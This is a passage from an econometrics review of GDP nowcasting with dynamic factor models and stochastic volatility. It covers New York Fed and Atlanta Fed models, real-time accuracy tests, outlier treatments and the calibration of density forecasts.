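Before the pandemic, the two models were about equally accurate until the last few weeks, when the new one was 7 percent more accurate. The redesign therefore did little to improve point nowcasts in ordinary years.

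After the pandemic, the errors more than doubled. The last column covers only ten quarters, and the first quarter of 2022 alone accounts for 39 percent of the squared error on the final day. The nowcast for that quarter was 4.1 percent, and the first official figure was −1.4 percent. Predicting 2 percent growth in all ten quarters would have given an RMSFE of 2.99, compared with the model's 2.77. This fits Siliverstovs's finding that the first model did no better than the historical average in expansions.

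The reconstruction also covers the collapse of 2020. The table follows the nowcast for the second quarter, at an annual rate.

| Date in 2020 | What changed | Nowcast, percent |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | – | 1.4 |
| April 3 | New parameters, pandemic factor switched on | −2.2 |
| Mid-April | Two regional manufacturing surveys | −16.4 |
| Early May | April employment figures | −143.1 |
| A week later | A better survey, revised outlier estimates | −105.4 |
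| Late July | Final nowcast | −36.6 |
| July 30 | First official estimate | −32.9 |

Even with stochastic volatility and outliers in the model, the May nowcast was for GDP to fall by more than 100 percent, which is impossible. The final nowcast was close, but its 68 percent interval was too narrow. The interval was 2.8 points wide, and the official figure was 3.7 points from the nowcast. In the third quarter, the interval was 2.7 points wide and the nowcast missed by 8 points.

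These nowcasts also depend on hindsight. The reconstruction starts the pandemic factor on April 1, 2020, but nobody had designed that factor yet, and a forecaster at the time could not have known that it should end in September. Almuzara and colleagues call the exercise a historical reconstruction because, as they acknowledge, the techniques are newer than most of the quarters being nowcast.

The reconstruction of late 2008 shows a different weakness. The nowcast for the fourth quarter rose to 2.7 percent on October 10, partly because import prices had come in lower than forecast. It ended at −2.6 percent, against a first official estimate of −3.8 that the BEA later cut to −6.3. Falling import prices were not a good sign for output that autumn, but the factor model's weights were based on average correlations, and the model does not describe how imports enter GDP.

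### Building GDP from its components

O’Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, try to fix this at the New York Fed by taking GDP out of the factor model. Their model nowcasts six components: consumption, investment, government spending, exports, imports and the change in inventories. It then adds them up approximately as the BEA does,

$$\hat g_{GDP} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, \hat g_k,$$

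where $w_k$ is each component's share of GDP in the previous quarter, with a negative sign for imports. The factor model underneath is similar to the 2.0 model but uses 43 series, with factors for consumption, investment and trade in place of the survey, labour and price factors.

The change matters most for series that are themselves part of GDP. On February 28, 2025, the January consumption figure lowered the component model's nowcast of first-quarter GDP growth by 1.84 points. January's monthly growth has a weight of one in quarterly growth, so one point less consumption growth in January lowers the quarter's consumption growth by one point, or four at an annual rate. Consumption is about 70 percent of GDP, so this lowers GDP growth by about 2.8 points. If the forecasts for other months and components stay the same, the 1.84-point drop therefore implies that January consumption growth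 was about 0.66 percentage points below the model's forecast. In the 2.0 model, a consumption surprise has a small weight that is much the same whichever month it refers to.

The two models differ most in how they treat imports. A positive surprise in imports raises the GDP nowcast in the 2.0 model, because imports usually grow when the economy does, but lowers it in the component model, because imports are subtracted in calculating GDP. In early 2025 companies seem to have stocked up on foreign goods before new tariffs took effect, and the January import figure alone cut the component model's nowcast by 2.01 percentage points. On April 18 the component model's nowcast was −3.16 percent, and the 2.0 model's was 2.58 percent.

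The BEA's first estimate, on April 30, was −0.3 percent, so both models missed by about 2.9 percentage points, in opposite directions. The 2.0 model gave too little weight to the import surge. The component model subtracted the imports but had no timely data showing that many of the goods had gone into inventories, which add to GDP and cancel the subtraction. O'Keeffe and Petrova had pointed out this risk before the release and calculated that the nowcast would be −0.79 percent if inventories fully offset the import surprises. That figure was much closer to the BEA's estimate.

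For a longer comparison, O'Keeffe and Petrova reconstructed weekly nowcasts from the second quarter of 2006 to the end of 2024 and compared them with GDP as published in April 2025. The component model's RMSFE was lower than the 2.0 model's in every week of the quarter, by about 15 percent on average. The 2.0 model tended to overestimate growth, and the component model removed most of that bias. The component model was about as accurate as professional forecasters.

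The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model also adds up components but forecasts them with separate methods. Over the 51 quarters from 2011 with available GDPNow nowcasts, the component model was more accurate until about six weeks before the official release, and GDPNow was more accurate after that, when most of the monthly data that enter GDP had arrived. The two New York models start about eight weeks earlier than GDPNow and give a full probability distribution, while GDPNow gives a single number.

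More data improves the nowcasts of some GDP components more than others. Between 22 weeks before the release and the day before it, the RMSFE fell from 2.3 to 1.3 points for consumption and from 8.9 to 4.8 for exports. The nowcasts for investment and government spending hardly improved, because those figures are quarterly. Inventories are about 1 percent of GDP but contribute a large share of the error, because they swing widely and are hard to predict.

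The 15 percent gain is probably somewhat too large. O'Keeffe and Petrova tried 36 component specifications and 29 of the standard type, and scored them on the same quarters used to judge the final model. The best score in such a search is usually partly due to luck. They also exclude the first quarter of 2009 and the middle two quarters of 2020 for every model. The 2009 quarter falls in the kind of deep recession where factor models have shown their largest gains over autoregressions.

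### A test on unrevised data

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues ran the most thorough real-time test of a DFM with SV. They rebuilt the US data as they stood on each day from January 2000 to December 2019, which gave about 3,600 vintages, and re-estimated the model on each one. Each estimation takes half an hour, so they ran up to 2,500 at once on rented cloud computers. They also had to remove traces of later data. For example, surveys are not revised, but their seasonal adjustment is, so they repeated the adjustment using only the data available on each date.

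The model has one factor and 29 series on real activity, without prices or financial variables. The table gives RMSFEs for GDP growth against the BEA's third estimate. The "basic" model has constant variances. The model in the next column adds drifting long-run growth and stochastic volatility, and the full model also adds outliers and different response times for each series. The New York Fed column shows results for the first Staff Nowcast, from 2002.

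| Days from the end of the quarter | AR(1) | Basic factor model | With trend and stochastic volatility | Full model | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 before | 2.4 | 2.53 | 2.40 | 2.26 | – |
| 90 before | 2.3 | 2.57 | 2.42 | 2.14 | 2.36 |
| 60 before | 2.1 | 2.21 | 2.04 | 1.88 | 2.18 |
| 30 before | 2.1 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| 30 after | 2.1 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.60 |

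The basic factor model did not significantly beat the AR(1) at any horizon, and it was worse until the last month of the quarter. This was partly because its fixed long-run average biased the nowcasts upward after about 2010. At the end of the quarter, the full model's RMSFE was about 30 percent lower than the AR(1)'s and 25 percent lower than the basic model's.

Most of the improvement over the version with stochastic volatility came from letting series respond to the factor at different speeds, by giving each one a loading on last month's factor as well as this month's. Car sales and housing starts jump early in an expansion and then fall back, while business surveys rise slowly and stay high. If every series must respond with the same timing, the surveys dominate and the estimated factor lags behind GDP. In the basic model, a one-standard-deviation surprise moved the GDP nowcast by 0.30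 points if it came from a survey and 0.04 if it came from data on actual activity. In the full model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.16.

The outlier term hardly changed average accuracy before 2020, but it made the nowcast steadier. Revisions to a good nowcast should be unpredictable, because a predictable revision means the model misused information it already had. In the version with stochastic volatility but no outliers or varied timing, each revision tended to reverse about 20 percent of the previous one, compared with 13 percent in the basic model. In the full model, the correlation between successive revisions was practically zero.

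Human forecasters are a stronger benchmark than an autoregression because they see the same monthly data as the model. In the middle of the quarter, the full model was more accurate than 80 percent of the individual participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and about as accurate as the survey's median. Early in the quarter, the model's RMSFE of 1.99 was not significantly different from the Federal Reserve staff's 1.88. Later in the quarter, the staff were clearly more accurate, with an RMSFE of 1.55 against the model's 1.82.

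The full model's forecasts were also inaccurate in 2020. On June 1 it forecast a sharp fall in output and a quick, partial rebound. This was closer to what happened than the long, shallow slump predicted by the version without varied timing. But the full model placed much of the rebound in May and June, so it underestimated both the fall in GDP in the second quarter and the recovery in the third.

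### The nowcast and the forecast

The full model's advantage over the AR(1) grows as the forecast date approaches the end of the quarter. Its RMSFE ratio against the AR(1) is about 0.94 and 0.93 at 180 and 90 days before the end of the quarter, 0.79 at 30 days before, and 0.70 at the end. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level only from the end of the quarter onward.

This is because the AR(1) stops improving once the previous quarter's GDP is out, while the factor model keeps adding data on the current quarter. A large gain over an autoregression at this stage therefore mainly reflects the value of current data. It is weak evidence that a factor model is the best way to use those data. A better test is to compare the factor model with other methods that use the same releases, such as GDPNow or a small regression on monthly indicators.

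At longer horizons, the drifting trend mattered most. For growth two years ahead, from 2010 to 2018, the full model had an RMSFE of 0.62 points, compared with 0.66 for the survey median and 1.14 for the projections of the Fed's policy committee. All three overestimated growth on average, by 0.37, 0.58 and 1.04 points respectively. The model's lead over the survey is small and rests on only about four separate two-year periods. The committee's large error comes from one persistent mistake about long-run growth, which using average growth over recent years would also have corrected.

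### Ways of treating outliers

Hong compared several treatments of extreme values in forecasting French GDP, with 27 series starting in 1980. One uses Student-t shocks, another uses rare large multipliers, here from 2 to 10, and a hybrid combines the two. The oldest deletes extreme values and treats them as missing. France lacks a ready archive of data vintages, so the test was pseudo-out-of-sample, using recent data but respecting publication delays.

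The table gives RMSFE ratios against a constant-variance factor model for nowcasts made at the end of the quarter. All models with stochastic volatility also have drifting long-run growth.

| Treatment | Forecasts from 2005 to September 2019 | Forecasts from 2005 to September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility only | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| With Student-t shocks | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| With rare large multipliers | 0.87 | 0.56 |
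| With both (hybrid) | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Stochastic volatility, extreme values deleted | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| Constant variance, extreme values deleted | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Hong's main result is that modelling outliers improved accuracy by 44 percent when the data included the pandemic, but stochastic volatility and a drifting trend improved it by 43 percent without an outlier term. Before the pandemic, outlier terms made no difference or made nowcasts slightly worse, and the hybrid was the least accurate of the models with stochastic volatility.

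Deleting extreme values greatly reduced accuracy in the longer sample. In 2020 those values were the evidence that the economy had collapsed, so a model that discarded them missed much of the fall. A car strike and a lockdown can produce equally extreme values in one series, but a lockdown moves many series at once, and a rule that screens each series separately cannot use that information.

The ranking after 2019 is fragile because a few quarters of 2020 dominate the squared errors. One month before the end of the quarter, the ratio was 1.73 for the Student-t model, 1.10 for the rare multipliers and 0.97 for the hybrid. Two months before, it was 0.48 for the Student-t model and 2.03 for the rare multipliers. Four and five months before, all of these models did worse than the constant-variance benchmark. The evidence for the hybrid is the most consistent, but Hong added it as an extension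 after seeing how the first two treatments had performed.

### What a track record can show

A record of live forecasts is the only evidence free of hindsight. It tests the whole operation, including data delays, changes in definitions and the staff's decisions about when to intervene. The New York Fed ran its first model for five years, including the pandemic, and then suspended it. A later reconstruction could have avoided that failure by including the remedy from the start.

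Live records are still far too short to rank good models, however, because only about 13 quarters ended between the relaunch in September 2023 and December 2026. If one model's true RMSFE is 10 percent lower than another's, and their errors are normal with a correlation of 0.8, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would on average reach 1.96 only after about 130 quarters, or more than 30 years. With a correlation of 0.95, it would still take about 40 quarters. A short record can be enough to identify a model that fails badly, but not to distinguish a modest lead over a rival from luck.

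Reconstructed nowcasts cover more quarters but involve some hindsight. The evaluator must also choose which official GDP estimate to score them against. For the first quarter of 2023, the final New York Fed nowcast was 1.9 percent, which missed the first official estimate of 1.1 percent by 0.8 points and the third estimate of 2.0 percent by 0.1. Over 2006–2019, the RMSFE of the New York Fed's 2.0 model on the day before the release was 1.14 points against the first estimate and 1.45 against the third.

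## Tests of density forecasts with and without stochastic volatility

Few studies of factor models both compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether the shock variances change over time and use scores that depend on the whole forecast distribution. Both are needed to measure what stochastic volatility adds.

### Calibration

A density forecast is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as its probabilities imply. For example, its 90 percent intervals should contain the outcome 90 percent of the time.

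Suppose errors in forecasting annualised GDP growth have a standard deviation of 4 points from 1970 to 1984 and 2 points afterwards. In 2000, a forecaster fits a constant-variance model to all thirty years. The average variance is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16. With a central forecast of 3 percent, the model's 90 percent interval runs from −2.2 to 8.2, while the correct interval is −0.3 to 6.3. The wider interval contains 99 percent of outcomes. The model also gives a 17 percent chance of falling output, when the true chance is 7 percent.

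Dropping the 1970s from the sample does not solve the problem. If the forecaster fits the model only to 1985–2007 and the standard deviation returns to 4 in 2008, the 90 percent interval contains 59 percent of outcomes. Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications of Time-Varying Volatility*, expect both mistakes in real data. A constant-variance model estimated on 1960–2005 would probably give far too wide a range for GDP growth in 2006, and one estimated on 1985–2008 would give too narrow a range for 2009.

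The logarithmic score penalises density forecasts that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow. It is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome, so higher is better. With normal errors, a forecast whose standard deviation is twice the true one loses 0.32 points per quarter on average, and one whose standard deviation is half the true one loses 0.81. A model that is slightly too cautious in calm years therefore loses less than one that is overconfident in a crisis.

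Researchers also check calibration with the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the forecast distribution at or below the outcome. If a model gave a 20 percent chance that growth would be at or below the actual figure, the PIT for that quarter is 0.2. The PITs of a calibrated model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster around 0.5 if the forecasts are too wide, and near 0 and 1 if they are too narrow.

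### A factor model of the euro area

Marcellino, Porqueddu and Venditti came closest to a controlled test of stochastic volatility's effect on density forecasts. Their model has one factor and nine series: euro-area GDP, two industrial production indexes, four surveys, the dollar-euro exchange rate and the gap between long-term and short-term US interest rates. The factor shocks and every idiosyncratic shock have random-walk volatility. They mainly compare it with the same model with all variances held constant, so any difference in accuracy comes from stochastic volatility.

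The data start in 1991, and the forecasts cover the 20 quarters from 2006 to 2010. The forecasts for each quarter start six months before it ends and stop one month after. They use revised data but respect publication delays. The version with stochastic volatility had the lower RMSFE from the earliest forecasts until about the middle of the quarter. After that, as industrial production figures for the quarter arrived, the two versions were about equally accurate.

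The early gain is consistent with the model responding more to each release when the factor is more volatile. The factor's estimated volatility rose sharply from 2007 and peaked in 2008. The test period therefore suits stochastic volatility, because it has a deep recession in the middle.

The next table gives the percentage of outcomes that fell inside each interval. A backcast is an estimate made after the quarter ends but before the GDP figure is published.

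| Interval | Backcast, constant variance | Backcast, SV | Nowcast, constant variance | Nowcast, SV | Next quarter, constant variance | Next quarter, SV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 32 | 41 | 32 | 42 | 30 |
| 50% | 59 | 59 | 56 | 47 | 58 | 48 |
| 70% | 77 | 86 | 73 | 73 | 61 | 71 |
| 80% | 86 | 91 | 79 | 82 | 65 | 73 |
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 88 | 89 | 74 | 77 |

With a constant variance, the 30 percent interval for the next quarter was too wide and contained 42 percent of outcomes, while the 90 percent interval was too narrow and contained only 74 percent. A constant variance produces this pattern when most quarters are calm and a few are extreme. Marcellino and his co-authors describe the constant-variance intervals as far too wide, which is true of the narrow intervals but not of the 90 percent interval.

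Stochastic volatility almost completely corrected the middle of the forecast distribution but raised the coverage of the 90 percent interval only from 74 to 77 percent. This is probably because the model can widen its intervals only after large shocks appear in the data, so a forecast made before the 2008 collapse still reflects the low volatility of the preceding period.

They tested the coverage of nine intervals at each of the three horizons. At the 10 percent significance level, coverage differed from its nominal level in 8 of the 27 cases with constant variances and in 3 with stochastic volatility. Chance would produce about 3 rejections.

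The PIT tests do not favour stochastic volatility. If a model is calibrated, its PITs, once converted to a normal scale, should have mean zero, variance one and no correlation over time. Testing these three properties at 14 forecast dates gives 42 tests per model. Based on the published p-values, 11 tests reject at the 10 percent level with constant variances and 15 with stochastic volatility. Seven of the 15 rejections concern the mean, compared with none for the constant-variance model, so the distributions with stochastic volatility had better widths but were more often off-centre. A joint test of all three properties rejected neither model at any date, but it has little power with 20 quarters.

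They also report logarithmic scores, but only for in-sample forecasts and only against a constant-growth forecast. The evidence that stochastic volatility improved the density forecasts therefore rests on the interval coverage.

### Pools of factor models for Germany and the United States

Eraslan and Schröder (2019), in *Nowcasting GDP with a large factor model space*, combined forecasts of German GDP from 65,536 factor models. Each model contains four fixed series, including GDP and industrial production, and one of the 2¹⁶ possible selections from sixteen others. Gibbs sampling would be far too slow for so many models, so they replaced it with a recursive formula for the variance:

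$$V_t = \kappa V_{t-1} + (1-\kappa)\,u_t^2.$$

Here $u_t$ is the latest error and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the weight on older errors declines. With $\kappa=0.85$, the latest month has a weight of 15 percent. The loadings and the factor autoregression also drift, but the idiosyncratic components have no autoregression, so these models are simpler than a full DFM with SV.

The forecasts cover each quarter from 2007 to early 2019. The table gives RMSFE ratios for the simple average of all the models, relative to the historical mean.

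| Weeks to the end of the quarter | Constant parameters | Drifting coefficients and volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| −5 (backcast) | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The flexible models were up to 10 percent more accurate from about five to two months before the end of the quarter, and somewhat less accurate at the longest and shortest horizons. Their advantage over other types of nowcasting model came mostly from the financial crisis. In calmer years, errors accumulated at a similar rate for all the models except the historical mean.

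This test cannot isolate the effect of stochastic volatility because it adds drifting coefficients at the same time. Eraslan and Schröder (2023), in *Nowcasting GDP with a pool of factor models and a fast estimation algorithm*, separated the two for US GDP, using the data vintage available at each forecast date. The table shows mean absolute errors, in percentage points of quarterly growth, for single models that use all the series. The errors are averaged over nine horizons, from eight months before the end of the quarter to its last month.

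| Version | 2010–2019 | 2010 to the third quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant parameters | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Stochastic volatility only | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Drifting coefficients only | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Stochastic volatility lowered the error by about 5 percent before the pandemic and 13 percent with the pandemic included. Drifting coefficients raised the error in both periods. The German results combine the two features, so they may understate what stochastic volatility contributed.

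Nearly nine-tenths of the gain in the longer sample comes from the horizons of one, four and seven months. Forecasters make all three forecasts in the middle month of a quarter, so a single month such as May 2020, when the first full month of lockdown data arrived, enters all three averages. One very bad month for the constant-variance model could therefore account for most of the gain.

Neither study scores density forecasts. Both build a distribution from the spread of point forecasts across the models, which reflects differences between the models but leaves out future shocks. For the US, the PITs confirmed that these distributions were too narrow. Eraslan and Schröder suggest this is because the models share many series and the method largely ignores parameter uncertainty.

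### In-sample fit and a weekly index for Ecuador

*Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) compares versions of a factor model by how well they fit past data. The model extracts one weekly factor from 17 Ecuadorian series for 2004–2024, such as GDP, vehicle sales, oil exports and bank deposits. The measure is the deviance information criterion (DIC),

$$\text{DIC} = \bar D + p_D,$$

where $\bar D$ is −2 times the log-likelihood, averaged over the posterior draws, and $p_D$ is a penalty for complexity. Lower is better.

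| Where the model has stochastic volatility | DIC, current factor only | DIC, current and lagged factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15,282 | 15,147 |
| Factor shocks only | 14,418 | 14,026 |
| Idiosyncratic shocks only | 13,453 | 13,536 |
| Both | 12,223 | 12,301 |

In the models without a lagged factor, stochastic volatility in the idiosyncratic shocks lowers the DIC by 1,829, about twice as much as stochastic volatility in the factor shocks. The researchers still chose stochastic volatility in the factor alone. With stochastic volatility in the idiosyncratic shocks, the index showed the 2020 slump as no worse than earlier recessions, although national sales had fallen by nearly 40 percent. When the variance of each series can jump, the model can attribute a simultaneous collapse in many series to separate shocks, which leaves less of the fall to the common factor.

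A good in-sample fit is weaker evidence than a good forecast because the model estimates each month's volatility using that month's shock. Suppose a series whose shocks normally have a standard deviation of 1 has a shock of 4. A model with stochastic volatility might raise that month's standard deviation to 3, which raises the log density of the shock from −8.9 to −2.9 and lowers the deviance by 12. A forecaster a month earlier would have used a standard deviation of 1 in either model, so both would have had a log score of −8.9.

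Stochastic volatility improves a density forecast only if changes in volatility last. If the next shock is 3, a forecast with a standard deviation of 3 has a log score 2.9 higher than one with a standard deviation of 1. If the next shock is 1, the wider forecast's log score is 0.65 lower. The DIC in the Ecuador study conditions on the estimated factors and volatilities, so a model with a separate volatility path for each series has much more freedom to fit past data, and the DIC's complexity penalty may not fully offset this.

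### Stochastic volatility in autoregressions

Tests of other types of model are longer and use real-time data. Clark (2011) forecast US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate with Bayesian vector autoregressions, and found that adding stochastic volatility materially improved the accuracy of density forecasts.

Clark and Ravazzolo compared the standard model of changing volatility, in which volatility follows a random walk, with several alternatives. These included volatility that returns to an average, shocks with fat tails, occasional jumps, and GARCH, in which today's variance is a fixed function of the last shock and the last variance. The two authors used single-series and vector autoregressions to forecast GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and a short-term interest rate up to eight quarters ahead, for the US from 1985 to 2011 and for the UK from 1990 to 2010.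 The random-walk version forecast best overall, by a larger margin for densities than for point forecasts.

These results show that stochastic volatility helps even in a model with no factors, which makes the autoregression with stochastic volatility an important benchmark. Without its factors, a DFM with stochastic volatility is a set of these autoregressions, so comparing the two measures what the factors add. Comparing the DFM with a constant-variance autoregression mixes the gain from the factors with the gain from stochastic volatility.

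In an invented example, half of all quarters are calm and half turbulent, and an autoregression's forecast errors have a variance of 1 in calm quarters and 4 in turbulent ones. The factor model lowers both variances by 10 percent, and the versions with stochastic volatility use the true variance for each quarter. The average log scores per quarter are as follows.

| | Constant variance | Stochastic volatility |
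|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.88 | −1.77 |
| Factor model | −1.82 | −1.71 |

The factor model with stochastic volatility scores 0.16 points higher than the constant-variance autoregression, but the factors account for only 0.05 of that. A study that reported only this comparison would overstate the factors' contribution about threefold. The autoregression with stochastic volatility also scores higher than the factor model with constant variance.

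Neither Marcellino and his co-authors nor Eraslan and Schröder included a univariate autoregression with stochastic volatility as a benchmark. Their tests can show whether stochastic volatility improves a factor model, but not whether the improved model gives better density forecasts than this autoregression. The benchmark would be easy to add, because it needs no panel and a researcher can estimate it separately for each series.

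### One extreme month

The main objection to random-walk volatility is that forecast ranges stay too wide after a single extreme value, as the car strike illustrated. Suppose a series with a variance of 1 has one shock of 10. The recursive formula with $\kappa=0.85$ raises the estimated variance to 0.85 + 0.15 × 100 = 15.85, so the next forecast interval is about four times as wide as it should be. After a year of ordinary shocks, it is still about 76 percent too wide.

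A slower formula reduces this problem but takes longer to adjust to lasting changes in volatility. With $\kappa=0.99$, the same shock widens the next interval by only 41 percent. But if the true standard deviation doubles permanently, the slow formula's estimate rises by only 16 percent in the first year, compared with 89 percent for the fast one.

Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, split volatility into a persistent part and a part that lasts one period. Their vector autoregression with short-lived volatility spikes performed best in the pandemic and in earlier volatile episodes. The New York Fed's factor model uses a similar approach. Dropping the extreme months is simpler, but Ertl, Fortin and Hlouskova (2024) point out that this requires knowing in advance when the outliers will occur.

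Even when a model separates persistent changes in volatility from one-off spikes, a shock of ten standard deviations looks the same in the month it hits whether it begins a volatile decade or is over in a month. The width of the next forecast therefore depends heavily on how common the model assumes one-off spikes to be. Later months provide the evidence to distinguish the two cases, so a test that ends soon after a crisis provides little evidence of how well a model does this.

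## The model as a benchmark for newer econometric models

Researchers can isolate the value of a new feature in a newer model by using a DFM with SV as the benchmark, just as they can isolate the value of the factors by using an autoregression with SV. If the new model and the benchmark differ only in that feature and forecast the same series from the same data, any gain in accuracy too large to be due to chance comes from the feature.

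Most new models change several features at once, and the gains from those features can overlap. In a hypothetical example, a DFM with SV has a CRPS of 1.00. Adding common volatility factors lowers it to 0.90, adding fat-tailed shocks instead lowers it to 0.85, and adding both lowers it to 0.80. The volatility factors lower the score by 10 percent on their own, but only about 6 percent in a model that already has fat-tailed shocks.

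### Common volatility factors

Mumtaz and Velasco come fairly close to a one-feature comparison. Their benchmark gives each of 105 series its own random-walk volatility. Their new model replaces these 105 separate paths with one or two common volatility factors. With one factor $s_t$, the shock variance of series $i$ is

$$\omega_{it} = \frac{e^{c_i s_t}}{\lambda_{it}},$$

where $c_i$ is the series' loading on the volatility factor and $\lambda_{it}$ is a random number that affects one series in one quarter. If $s_t$ rises by 1, the variance of a series with a loading of 0.5 rises by 65 percent, and the variance of a series with a loading of 2 rises about sevenfold. If $\lambda_{it}$ is 0.1, the variance of that series is ten times as large for that quarter only, which produces the fat-tailed Student-t shocks.

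Pooling many series makes changes in volatility easier to detect, because a single squared shock is a noisy measure of one series' variance. If all 105 series had the same volatility loading and independent shocks, averaging across them would cut the typical error in one quarter's variance estimate from a factor of about nine to about 24 percent. In practice, loadings differ and shocks are correlated, so the improvement is smaller, but the common factor can still adjust much sooner.

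The estimated volatility factor rises sharply in the financial crisis and the pandemic, and its correlation with a widely used index of macroeconomic uncertainty is above 0.8. In March 2008 the factor was near its average, and the two models' median forecasts for GDP growth were almost the same. By March 2009 the factor had risen a lot, and the new model's forecast distribution had shifted toward lower growth and put more probability on a deep fall. Actual GDP growth was then around the 3rd percentile of its history.

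The new model also has the Student-t shocks, lets volatility affect expected growth, and replaces the random walk in volatility with a vector autoregression. The results therefore measure what all the changes together add to the benchmark.

### Results before and after 2020

Both models use data from 1965 onward and forecast four series one and two years ahead in a pseudo-out-of-sample test from 1992 to mid-2025. The table gives one-year-ahead results for the new model with two ordinary factors and one volatility factor, relative to the two-factor benchmark.

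| Target | Benchmark CRPS, to 2019 | CRPS ratio, to 2019 | RMSFE ratio, to 2019 | Benchmark CRPS, to mid-2025 | CRPS ratio, to mid-2025 | RMSFE ratio, to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.011 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Employment | 0.011 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.491 | 0.017 | 0.62 |
| Consumer prices | 0.005 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.388 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0.396 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

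Before the pandemic, the new model's density forecasts were about 30 percent more accurate for employment, inflation and the federal funds rate, and these gains were statistically significant. Its density forecasts for GDP were no more accurate. Point forecasts changed much less, improving by 7 percent for inflation and worsening by 8 percent for GDP and 13 percent for the federal funds rate.

One comparison in the paper changes only the number of volatility factors. Adding a second raised the pre-pandemic CRPS ratio for employment from 0.71 to 0.94 and left the other three ratios almost unchanged. One volatility factor was therefore enough, and the gain for employment depends heavily on using only one.

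The gain for the federal funds rate probably comes from a fault in the benchmark. If a forecast is calibrated and its errors are normal, its CRPS is about 0.56 times its RMSFE. The benchmark's CRPS for the federal funds rate was 0.388 and its RMSFE was 0.398, a ratio of 0.97. With normal errors, putting all the probability on the central forecast would have given a better score, about 0.32, and a score of 0.388 implies a forecast distribution about 3.7 times as wide as it should be.

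The ratio of the new model's CRPS (0.26) to its RMSFE (0.45) is 0.57, so its forecast ranges were about the right width. The benchmark had better central forecasts, and with ranges of the right width its CRPS would have been about 0.22, better than the new model's. A researcher could have tested this easily by rescaling the benchmark's ranges according to its past errors.

### When the benchmark breaks down

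With the years after 2019 included, the new model's CRPS ratio for employment is 0.017, an apparent 98 percent improvement that comes mainly from the benchmark's forecasts getting worse. The benchmark's CRPS rose from 0.011 to 0.491 and its RMSFE from 0.021 to 3.252, while the new model's CRPS barely changed, from about 0.0078 to 0.0083.

These errors are in logarithms, so an error of 0.021 is about 2 percent of employment. An error of 3.252 means a forecast that is 26 times too high or 96 percent too low, while actual US employment fell by about 14 percent in the spring of 2020. The benchmark's forecasts had broken down, so the ratio of 0.017 does not measure how much common volatility factors usually help. Mumtaz and Velasco also attribute the extreme ratios to a few very large errors, mainly in the pandemic, and treat the pre-pandemic results as the cleaner comparison.

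The new model's point forecasts for employment broke down too. Its RMSFE was 2.0 instead of 3.3, a ratio of 0.62, but forecasts with either RMSFE are useless. A model can have such a bad RMSFE and still have a good CRPS if a few of its simulated futures explode. Suppose 1 percent of the simulated futures are too high by 100 and the rest are exactly right. The average forecast is then too high by 1, but the CRPS is only 0.01² × 100 = 0.01. The median forecast would be exactly right, so a researcher could avoid the problem by using medians as point forecasts.

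Random-walk volatility may have caused the benchmark's breakdown. Daichi Hiraki, Siddhartha Chib and Yasuhiro Omori estimated volatility for 20 US series in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* and found the largest volatility shocks in employment. In their model, quarterly shocks to employment's log variance have a standard deviation of 1.15, and 78 percent of a deviation from the average log variance remains after a quarter. After two years, the most volatile 5 percent of simulated paths starting from the average would have at least 20 times the normal variance, or at least 200 times if volatility followed a random walk with shocks of the same size. The pandemic also raised the starting level of volatility, which a random walk does not pull back down.

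A simple method could still forecast employment in this period. Mumtaz and Velasco also compared the models with a quantile regression, which estimates chosen percentiles of the outcome. For employment, its only predictors are past values of employment. They scored the tails with a version of the CRPS that weights very low or very high outcomes more heavily, where a lower score is better. One year ahead over the full period, the benchmark DFM's score was 45 times the quantile regression's in the lower tail and 25 times in the upper tail. The new model was more accurate than the quantile regression in both tails.

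The new model failed on GDP, where its CRPS over the full period was 1.75 times the benchmark's one year ahead and 2.55 times two years ahead. The same few quarters therefore account for both this large loss and the new model's huge gain on another series.

The significance tests for employment are also hard to interpret. The paper marks the version with one volatility factor, which has a ratio of 0.017, as significant at the 1 percent level, but does not mark the version with two, which has a ratio of 0.022, as significant even at 10 percent. The benchmark's very large errors account for almost all of the difference in forecast loss in both cases, so a Diebold-Mariano test should give nearly the same result for both.

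### Two factors or four

The number of factors in the benchmark also affects the measured gain. Before the pandemic, a benchmark with four factors had a lower RMSFE for GDP than one with two factors, by 6 percent one year ahead and 11 percent two years ahead. But its CRPS for inflation was 18 percent higher one year ahead and 35 percent higher two years ahead. The next table compares the new model with four ordinary factors and one volatility factor against each benchmark, one year ahead and before the pandemic.

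| Target | CRPS ratio, two-factor benchmark | CRPS ratio, four-factor benchmark | RMSFE ratio, two-factor benchmark | RMSFE ratio, four-factor benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Employment | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Consumer prices | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

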